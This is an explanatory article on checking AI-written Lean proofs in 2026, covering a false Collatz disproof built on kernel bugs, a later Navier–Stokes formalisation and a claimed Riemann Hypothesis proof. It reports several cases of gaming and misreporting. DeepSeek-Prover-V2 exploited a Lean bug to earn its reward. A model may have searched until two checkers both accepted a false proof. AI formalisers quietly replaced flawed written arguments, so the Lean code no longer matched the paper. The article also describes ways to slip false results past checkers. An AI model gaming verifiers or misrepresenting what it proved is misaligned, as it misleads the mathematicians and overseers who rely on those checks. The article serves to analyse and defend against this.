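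A third checker, lean4lean, would not have been a good choice, because its code for inductive types was ported from Lean's kernel along with the bug. AI judges trained on the same material also share errors, but here the common source is easy to identify.

The case also shows a limit to the usual argument for cross-checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is true, and it makes cross-checking excellent protection against accidents. If two kernels each mishandled one honest proof in a million, independently, both would mishandle the same proof about once in a trillion.

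But a person or program looking for bugs doesn't submit proofs at random. The Collatz proof only needed each of the two checkers to have some bug, not necessarily the same one, and the two bugs to fit together in one proof. If each kernel has a 20% chance of containing a bug that an attacker can find, the chance that two independent kernels both do is 4%, and for three it is 0.8%. The 20% is invented, and the calculation ignores the extra work of fitting the bugs together. Adding kernels still helps, but the chance of a false proof passing is nowhere near as low as one in a trillion.

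Formal proofs are easier to recheck than refereed ones when a check turns out to be faulty. Whenever somebody fixes a Lean kernel, a computer can recheck old proofs, but a referee can't easily reread every paper they have approved. Brossard recommends rechecking any Lean proof that matters to security after such a fix.

### How much of this was the AI's doing

De Moura said publicly of the episode that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. It is unclear how much of the exploit was the AI's idea, which weakens the Collatz proof as evidence for his claim.

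The postmortem establishes that Kumar had AI assistance and that the proof was built to fit both bugs. A comment published with *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a second-hand account in which Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses Candle. If it is right, Kumar was demonstrating a weakness in a rival checker, and the proof isn't an example of an AI system cheating when asked for honest mathematics.

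There are only guesses about how the proof came to fit nanoda's bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported publicly. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had recently become strong enough to find them. Or the model, if it could run both checkers, might have varied the bad expression until both accepted it, much as AlphaEvolve searched for whatever its evaluators would accept.

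If the model needed the public report, users who update their checkers promptly are fairly safe, but if models can find such bugs unaided, users are also exposed to bugs that nobody has reported. Another case from that month supports Breitner's hypothesis a little. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, describe a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bugs found in August are weaker support, because people were looking for them by then.

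The best example of an AI prover exploiting Lean without being asked to is DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. As described earlier, it appeared to prove some theorems because an old version of Lean failed to report an error. DeepSeek had trained the model by rewarding proofs that Lean accepted, so a false proof that Lean accepted earned the same reward as a real one. The model didn't need to understand the bug to exploit it. The bug wasn't in Lean's kernel, and comparator would probably have rejected the proofs.

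### Other faults found in 2026

The table compares the Collatz bug with other faults in Lean. A "yes" means a false proof could get through the check named at the top of the column.

| Fault | Part that failed | Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Comparator with up-to-date nanoda as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug, fixed in 4.32.1 | Kernel | No | No |
| Collatz bug, fixed in 4.32.2 | Kernel | Yes | No |
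| Unrecognised statements, fixed in 4.33.0 | Kernel | Yes | No |
| Clashing names, fixed in 4.33.0 | Kernel | No | No |
| Module bug, fixed in 4.33.0 | Module system | No | No |
| Missing induction hypothesis, fixed after 4.33.0 | Kernel | Probably yes | No |
| "Proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | Compiled code | No | No |

Hulin's bug let the kernel accept a definition containing an undefined variable. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and comparator's export step prevents the exploit.

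Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve changes that repair or harden the system. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one in the Collatz proof. Two of the five, the Collatz bug and one involving `Prop`, could let an invalid proof past comparator if it used only Lean's kernel. `Prop` is the part of Lean's type system that holds statements, and the kernel sometimes failed to detect that an expression might simplify to it. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This is harmless for proofs, but the same rule applied to data would make 0 equal to 1, so the kernel has to keep proofs and data apart.

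Version 4.33.0 still contained at least one more bug of this kind. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a proof of `False` that exploits the kernel's rule for induction. To prove something for every natural number by induction, you prove it for zero, then assume it holds for k (the induction hypothesis) and prove it for k + 1. The kernel kept a record of which expressions it had found to be equal, and under rare conditions the record gave different results at different stages of building the rule. As a result, one part of the rule required an induction hypothesis that another part didn't supply.

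The affected kernels rebuild the same broken rule from the exported data, so running Lean's kernel again wouldn't have exposed the bug. Nanoda builds the rule independently and rejects the proof. The test page lists results for 18 checkers, of which 12 reject the proof and four accept it. One of the four is an old version of Lean's kernel, and another is called "parse-only", which suggests that it doesn't check proofs at all. (The 12 are not quite 12 separate opinions, since some of their names suggest that they descend from nanoda.)

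The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem looks the most alarming and is the easiest to catch. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a very short file that Lean's editor marked with blue ticks. The company found the fault while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6.

Some functions in Lean have both a logical definition, which the kernel uses to check proofs, and compiled code, which runs faster. The two are supposed to agree, but they didn't for one function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

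The file used `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, so the kernel never accepted that result as proved. Typing `#print axioms` shows the axiom beside the standard three, and comparator would reject the axiom unless the user had allowed it. Trail of Bits says this is not a soundness bug in the kernel. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement itself five days later.

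Other proof assistants have bugs too. In 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven in Rocq. The table leaves out these bugs because comparator works only with Lean.

The table supports using Comparator with both Lean's kernel and an up-to-date nanoda. Comparator with Lean's kernel alone stops most of these faults, and adding nanoda stops the others. OpenAI's settings for its manuscripts don't include a nanoda recheck. This is no reason to suspect that those Lean proofs exploit a bug, but a recheck would cover the faults most likely to matter when an AI system wrote the proof.

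### Would anyone notice the next one?

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is signed by Max and Thomas, who have bet each other $256. Max wins if, within a year of the post, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Either a mistranslated statement or a bug in Lean would count as a flaw.

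It's unclear whether the Collatz proof would have met these terms. Gopinathan's report came three days after the proof was published, but few people may have looked at first, so the flaw didn't necessarily take three days to find. According to the comment published with the post, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

Max expects to win because companies will train models on whether Lean accepts their proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also asks whether OpenAI's staff found all the bugs they have reported to Lean's developers by looking for them, or discovered some when a model exploited them in training.

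Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects AI systems to exploit new bugs, but thinks people will catch them quickly. A trick that gets past the kernel usually looks wrong when examined in another way. For example, if you write the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. A program could run that test on every definition in a suspicious proof. Comparator's exported file also contains no code that can run, so experts can inspect it safely.

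Thomas's argument is convincing for a proof that people already suspect, as they did the Collatz disproof because of what it claimed. A false lemma deep inside a proof of something everyone believes would attract much less suspicion, and Thomas worries about an exploit hidden in an enormous amount of code. Automated tests can cover even a file as long as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone must first think of the right test.

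### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura's answer to kernel bugs is to have more kernels. Slides from a Lean presentation in June 2026 list nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn alongside the main kernel, and mention a public website where anyone can submit their own. The postmortem on the Collatz episode argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two kernels to pass both. The organisation that develops Lean promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers.

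Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the kernel contains too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his Machine Logic post about the Collatz proof, he questions why a feature as complicated as nested inductive types has to be in the part of the program that everyone must trust. He also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and that a severe new one could appear tomorrow.

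Isabelle's kernel has only a few basic rules of logic. Other code constructs inductive types from them, and the kernel checks each step. If that code has a bug, the construction fails and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. In Lean, the kernel itself accepts the definition of an inductive type and generates the rules for reasoning about it, so a mistake there can produce a false theorem. The Collatz bug and the missing induction hypothesis were both mistakes of this kind.

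In return for its larger kernel, Lean can run user-defined functions while it checks a proof, and many proofs rely on this. Lean also keeps each finished proof as an object that it can export. Isabelle usually doesn't keep the proof, because it relies on its programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create a theorem, and it can discard the steps once the theorem exists. That makes it harder to check the proof afterwards with a separately written checker.

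So de Moura's remedy depends on proof objects, which Paulson's preferred design normally does without. A small kernel is probably better protection for honest work, because it has fewer places for a bug. But if a proof comes from an AI system that may have searched for bugs, it helps to be able to check the same file with several kernels, and to check it again after someone has repaired them. A smaller kernel is also easier to reimplement, so Lean would benefit from Paulson's advice even if it kept its proof objects.

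Breitner has begun work on a compromise, a project called lean-inductive-models. It is meant to translate Lean's inductive types into simpler ones after a proof is finished, so that a checker for a simpler logic could confirm the result. Users would keep Lean's current features without having to trust its handling of the more complicated types.

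## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a verified theorem and an unverified paper

In the Collatz episode, Lean accepted a false proof. OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result seems sound, but parts of it differ from the 166-page paper OpenAI released with it, so it doesn't show that the paper's argument is right.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. But for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

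OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, answers that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

### The theorem that Lean checked

The equations are

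∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (roughly, its thickness), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

Clay's official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the prize problem. A and B say that a smooth solution always exists when there is no outside force. C and D say that with some smooth force, a smooth solution can fail to exist. A and C are about ordinary infinite space, while B and D are about periodic space.

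OpenAI claims C and D. According to the description of its code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean files prove two theorems for every positive viscosity:

- In infinite space, there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time.
- In periodic space, there are a smooth periodic starting velocity and a smooth periodic force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

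Neither theorem settles whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be trivial. You can invent any flow you like and calculate the force that would produce it. The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while this force stays smooth. The flow in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes increasingly slender. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the vortex's core has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2 − h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The core's kinetic energy is roughly its volume times its speed squared, or

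τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

As τ approaches zero, the speed grows without limit, but the energy in the core shrinks to nothing.

The paper's main theorem is more specific than the summary of the Lean code. In the paper, the fluid starts at rest, the force acts only in a bounded region for a limited time, and the flow blows up at time 1. Anyone relying on these details should check whether the Lean theorem includes them.

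OpenAI provides instructions for rechecking the proof with comparator, but doesn't mention in its announcement a recheck with nanoda or any other external checker. The code uses a version of Lean that should include the fix for the Collatz bug. A mistake in the formal statement is a more likely problem, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Fortnow. The reader presumed that somebody had already checked the statement carefully.

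Experts seem to accept the proof. Mathematicians believe it is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, though it still awaited further scrutiny. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who has criticised the formalisation, also thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. But none of these accounts describes a line-by-line comparison of the Lean statement with Clay's.

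### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Hansen's criticism is about the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof written by an AI system can be correct even if the written proof it supposedly translates is wrong. Their first example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a bad proof of it. The proof said that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 when p(0) is actually 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1.

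They asked the model to translate this argument into a Lean proof that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. No faithful translation could have compiled, because Lean would have rejected the false factorisation. The model replaced it with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof compiled could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

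In their second example, the original proof correctly showed that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square grid of numbers that is its own mirror image across the diagonal), then the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The original proof first changed coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal became zero. The model's Lean proof skipped that step. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the sum is a² + 2b² + c², and for a symmetric matrix of any size it is also a sum of squares. The Lean proof is arguably better than the original, but it doesn't check the original.

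Both examples have the same cause. The AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but Lean doesn't compare the code with the written argument. If the written argument has a mistake, the system has to depart from it to get the code accepted.

### Four derivatives or five

The first Navier–Stokes example from Bastounis and colleagues is Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a derivative. Let F be a function on a square where anything that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. Let N be the rate of change in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹F be the function whose rate of change in that direction is F. (Both functions average zero over the square.) Finally, let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper's bound is

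‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

and the closest Lean theorem amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where the constants C and K don't depend on F.

The Lean bound is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ includes one more order of derivatives than ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ and is therefore at least as large. The paper's bound implies the Lean bound, but not the other way round. For example, if F is a sine wave that repeats 100 times across the square, each derivative makes it 200π, or about 628, times larger. If C and K are equal, the Lean bound on N⁻¹F is then about 628 times as large as the paper's.

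The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. Apart from a constant, undoing N means dividing each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This divisor is never zero for the waves in F, but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the division makes the wave 34 times larger. In general, the division enlarges a wave by at most a factor proportional to |k|, the size of the frequency.

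If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the answer costs a factor of |k|^m, and undoing N costs another |k|. That leaves

|k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = |k|⁻³.

The number of frequencies of size about R is proportional to R, so together they contribute about R × R⁻³ = R⁻², and the total over all sizes is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a series whose terms shrink like |k|⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F.

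The paper's count looks right, so its stronger bound is probably true, and Lean proved a weaker one. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in other Lean theorems in the repository. The weaker bounds were evidently enough for the Lean proof, since Lean accepted the final theorem.

### A different bound on the pressure

The other example comes from the paper's treatment of uniqueness. A flow that blows up doesn't by itself rule out a smooth flow with the same starting velocity and force. Lemma 10.5 therefore shows that w, the difference between the velocities of two solutions, is zero.

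One step estimates the "pressure flux", an integral that combines w with the difference between the two pressures near the edge of a region of radius about R. Let B measure the size of w in this region, and let A measure its gradient, or how sharply w changes from place to place. In the paper, the flux is at most

(C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)],

while in the Lean code it is at most

C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

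The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A. If R = 100 and B = 0.01, the paper's bound is about 0.001, ignoring the constants. The Lean bound is about 0.0002 if A is 0.01, but about 0.011 if A is 1. So which bound is tighter depends on w.

The arguments differ too. Both use operations called Riesz transforms, which help to recover the pressure from the velocity. The paper cites a known theorem that limits how much these transforms can increase a function's size, measured in a particular way. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by turning the problem into one about gradients and measuring their size in a way that makes the necessary limit much easier to prove. This step introduces A into the bound.

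The detour may be there because a proof in Lean can't rely on a citation. If a theorem isn't in Mathlib, somebody has to prove it, and an AI system that is free to change the argument may find it easier to avoid using the theorem. The Lean version is also stronger in one way, because it holds at every moment in the period, while the paper's bound holds at "almost every" moment.

Bastounis and colleagues say that finding such mismatches takes a lot of careful manual work. But when they asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, it described each mismatch in less than four minutes. They had told it where to look and what they suspected, which made the task much easier than searching the whole paper.

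They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. In both of their examples, the written proof and the Lean proof could each be right. Based on a preliminary look, they also predict that OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very probably has substantial mistranslations.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

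Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate all of mathematics faithfully, because doing so is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

Bastounis and colleagues start their argument with a textbook that lists polynomial equations, each with a number n and at least nine unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation and defines n* as the smallest n for which it has no solution in whole numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then n* doesn't exist and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator would then have to refuse to translate the remark, so the translator must know whether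 n* exists.

Suppose the translator has an oracle that can determine whether any program will stop. For any n, the translator can ask about a program that searches for a solution and stops when it finds one. If the program will run forever, that n has no solution, so n* exists. But if every n has a solution, the translator can keep asking about 0, 1, 2 and so on without ever learning that n* doesn't exist. The researchers prove that no other method works in every case either. They then define n* in more complicated ways to get even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

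They also show how a translation can go wrong. In the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so n* doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean code that uses this function sets n* to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

This is a real hazard when people check formal statements. Mathlib's integral also returns 0 when a function has no finite integral. A careless definition of "bounded kinetic energy" could therefore count a flow with infinite energy as having none. (In OpenAI's theorem, that mistake would make the proof harder, because it would have to rule out those flows as well.)

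The impossibility result has little bearing on checking an ordinary paper, because it applies to a translator that must give a correct answer for every text in an infinite family. A translator that can return "I don't know" doesn't have to solve the impossible cases. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs stop, even though no program can solve the halting problem in general.

A translator could also avoid the difficulty by making the statement to be proved say that n* exists and that the algebra holds for it. The translator can write this without knowing whether it is true. If n* doesn't exist, the statement is false and a sound checker won't accept a proof of it. This translation seems at least as faithful to the author's meaning as refusing to translate.

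The two versions of Lemma 8.6 differ by one derivative, which a reader can see by comparing them. Neither this mismatch nor the other Navier–Stokes mismatch involves an undecidable question. The more likely cause is that nobody required the Lean code to follow the paper lemma by lemma.

Evidence from practice is more worrying than the theory. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book. But in a forum discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, Jack McCarthy said he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

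### One proof or two

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is possible, but the published examples look more like one plan carried out differently in places. The Lean code has counterparts to both Lemma 8.6 and the pressure estimate. Mathematicians have no agreed test for whether two proofs are the same, so the dispute could go on indefinitely.

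It also doesn't help OpenAI much, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that isn't in the paper. The newspaper's account, written after a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, mentions no correction to the paper or the code.

Some corrections might be easy. OpenAI could change m + 4 to m + 5 in Lemma 8.6, provided the rest of the paper still holds with the weaker bound. It could also list the closest Lean theorem beside each lemma and describe any differences. Bastounis and colleagues also considered translating the Lean proof back into English, but point out that somebody would then have to check the translation.

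### The theorem, the lemmas and the method

The Lean proof is strong evidence for the theorem, as long as the formal statement matches Clay's. It would remain strong evidence even if somebody found a serious mistake in the paper.

It is much weaker evidence for the paper's lemmas. Suppose that the paper has 100 lemmas and that each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong as written. The chance that at least one is wrong is

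1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A Lean proof of the final theorem by a somewhat different route hardly changes the chance that the paper misstates a lemma, because the theorem can be true even if a lemma is misstated. A Lean proof of all 100 lemmas exactly as written would reduce that chance to almost zero. Most of the errors would probably be minor, but even a wrong exponent matters to someone who wants to use the lemma on another equation. For now, they would be safer using the version that Lean has checked.

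Mathematicians want the paper mainly for its method. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably provide new tools for studying complicated flows. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who also worked on AlphaEvolve, said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help advance the field.

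The Lean code is of limited help to these readers. If they get stuck on a step in the paper, knowing that the theorem is true doesn't help them decide whether the step is wrong or just badly explained. They can look for the same step in the code, but may find a different bound with a different proof.

Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable proof. This works well for establishing who proved it first, but it also gives an AI company less reason to hurry with a readable proof, because the company can get the credit without one.

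## The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines of code and no comments. The proof had no accompanying paper, unlike OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem ten weeks earlier, which came with a paper that Lean hadn't checked.

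The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and a standard technique extends the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how evenly the primes spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes below a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of some 37.6 billion.

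Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one also appeared a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge said the cynical interpretation of the timing was false. But anyone with a large enough computer could check the proof without relying on his word.

### What each check rules out

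Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. The first was a clean build, in which Lean compiled every file without an error. This rules out missing files and any dependence on something only Alpöge had. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that dozens of people built the archive and got the same exported proof, a file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Building Lean code also runs it, so malicious code in the archive could tamper with the computer or download something. A second build, in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, produced the same file.

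A clean build is weak evidence on its own, since Lean will compile a proof that contains `sorry`.

Next, volunteers confirmed that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Otherwise, someone could have substituted an easier definition of the zeta function without changing the wording of the theorem.

But a file can also change what a statement means without modifying Mathlib. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes + mean multiplication for natural numbers. The second proves 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The example passes a build, a recheck of the compiled file and `#print axioms`, and Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

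The third check was for axioms. Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so he hadn't assumed the hypothesis as an axiom or left a `sorry` in the proof. A text search also found no `sorry`, no new axioms and no shortcuts that bypass the kernel. The list of axioms is better evidence than the search, because a program can add an axiom without the word `axiom` appearing in its source code.

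The fourth check, a comparison with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, would catch a trick like Rute's. Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement, and people also read the underlying definitions.

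*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement in a journal 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have chosen the wording to suit this proof. Many of the Erdős problems had no statement that had been reviewed as carefully.

Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to get Robin's inequality, which says that

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n

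for every whole number n above 5,040. Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and e^γ is about 1.781. At n = 5,040 the inequality just fails, since σ(n) is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,877.

Mathematicians already knew that Robin's inequality is true for all these n exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The inequality is a good test of the formal statement because it involves only divisors and logarithms, so a Lean proof of it would settle the hypothesis even if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function had a subtle mistake.

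The fifth safeguard was to check the exported file, which is plain data, instead of the original code. This matters more than usual because nobody has read the 17 million lines. Some of Alpöge's code also skips the checks in Lean's frontend. The bad definition in the false Collatz proof got in the same way. There are legitimate reasons to skip those checks, but doing so leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

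Lean's kernel then replayed all the files and accepted them, which rules out ordinary gaps in the logic unless the kernel has a relevant bug. The last check was to run other kernels. The table includes running times from Sutherland's log, as given in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

| Checker | Language | Relation to the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | C++ | The official checker | Accepted every module |
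| nanoda | Rust | Written separately | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows Lean's kernel closely | Accepted every module, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit |
| con-leche | Lean | A new program with a proof of its consistency | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | Accepted the export |

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, quoted by Mint, certifying that "both the statement and the proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis were correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean both endorsed it.

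### A checker that comes with a proof

Con-leche and con-ron didn't exist when the false Collatz proof appeared in July. Joachim Breitner, who had reviewed the fix for that bug, first tried to build a "verifying" checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says he explained the idea to Claude on 30 July and worked on it for several weeks. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but writing a justification for every step made it too slow.

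Con-leche is a "verified" checker. One proof about the program covers everything it will ever accept, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche is also fast, executing about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

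The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type in Lean, and a member of that set to each item of the type. Since statements are types in Lean, a proof of a statement corresponds to a member of the statement's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

This argument rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof. It also addresses the possibility that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Cross-checking can't do that, because every kernel that correctly implements inconsistent rules will accept the same false proofs.

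But the argument makes its own assumptions, including that the set theory is consistent. Con-leche's proof follows a model by Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean. Carneiro (2024) says in *Lean4Lean* that his earlier work showed Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when you add any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect adding them to cause a contradiction, but nobody can rule one out from the standard axioms alone.

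Another assumption is that the official kernel correctly accepted con-leche's proof. This is somewhat circular, since con-leche is supposed to protect against bugs in the official kernel. But other kernels can check the same proof. Nanoda accepts a 669-megabyte test named after con-leche on Lean's public test site for checkers, and the test is apparently an export of the program and its proof.

Finally, the proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the library that handles very large numbers, could make the compiled program behave differently from the source code. The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier exploited a mismatch of this kind.

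Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, is meant to deal with that risk. Breitner made the translation with AI, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows the same checking algorithm. Compiler bugs could make both programs accept a bad proof only if they affected both in the same way, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that Rust's compiler has the same bug as Lean's. Breitner's proof still relies on Aeneas to represent the Rust program accurately.

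Neither proof addresses what the theorem being checked means. Con-leche could accept a valid proof of Rute's 1 + 0 = 0, so it is still necessary to compare the theorem's statement with Mathlib's.

### The runs that hadn't finished

On the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, three runs still had no verdict. Two were checks of the full export, one with Lean's default kernel and one with its "paranoid" kernel. The paranoid kernel is apparently the one de Moura describes, which is built to stop rather than give a wrong answer if the computer's memory becomes corrupted. The third was the part of the official comparator run that passes the main proof to the kernels. Kevin Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator.

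It is unclear how these runs ended. The joint statement came out before they finished, and IBTimes Australia's December report, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), doesn't give their results, but it mentions no challenge to the Lean proof.

The missing results would add less assurance than they might seem to, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every module and four other programs had accepted the proof. Comparator had also completed a full run on Robin's inequality, whose proof contains the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so that run should have checked most of the same material.

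Volunteers found that some checkers that came with a newer version of Lean couldn't read the older export format, and that one module compiled slightly differently each time, though this didn't change the proof. But no checker had rejected the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero".

### When agreement between checkers is strong evidence

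AI judges often make the same mistakes, so ten approvals can be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The false Collatz proof also passed two faulty checkers. The agreement on Alpöge's proof is much stronger evidence, for four reasons.

The first is that people wrote some of the programs separately. The five programs in the table are better counted as three designs (the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche), because Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and con-ron is a translation of con-leche.

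The checkers also apply the same precise rules, so they can't disagree about how much detail a proof needs, as the experts did about Aletheia's proof of Problem 8. If one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, the cause is usually a bug. But the rules aren't completely settled. Lean's test site has 97 invalid proofs that checkers should reject, 150 valid ones that they should accept, and 30 unusual cases where either answer is fine. As far as anyone knows, none of the 30 could lead to a false theorem.

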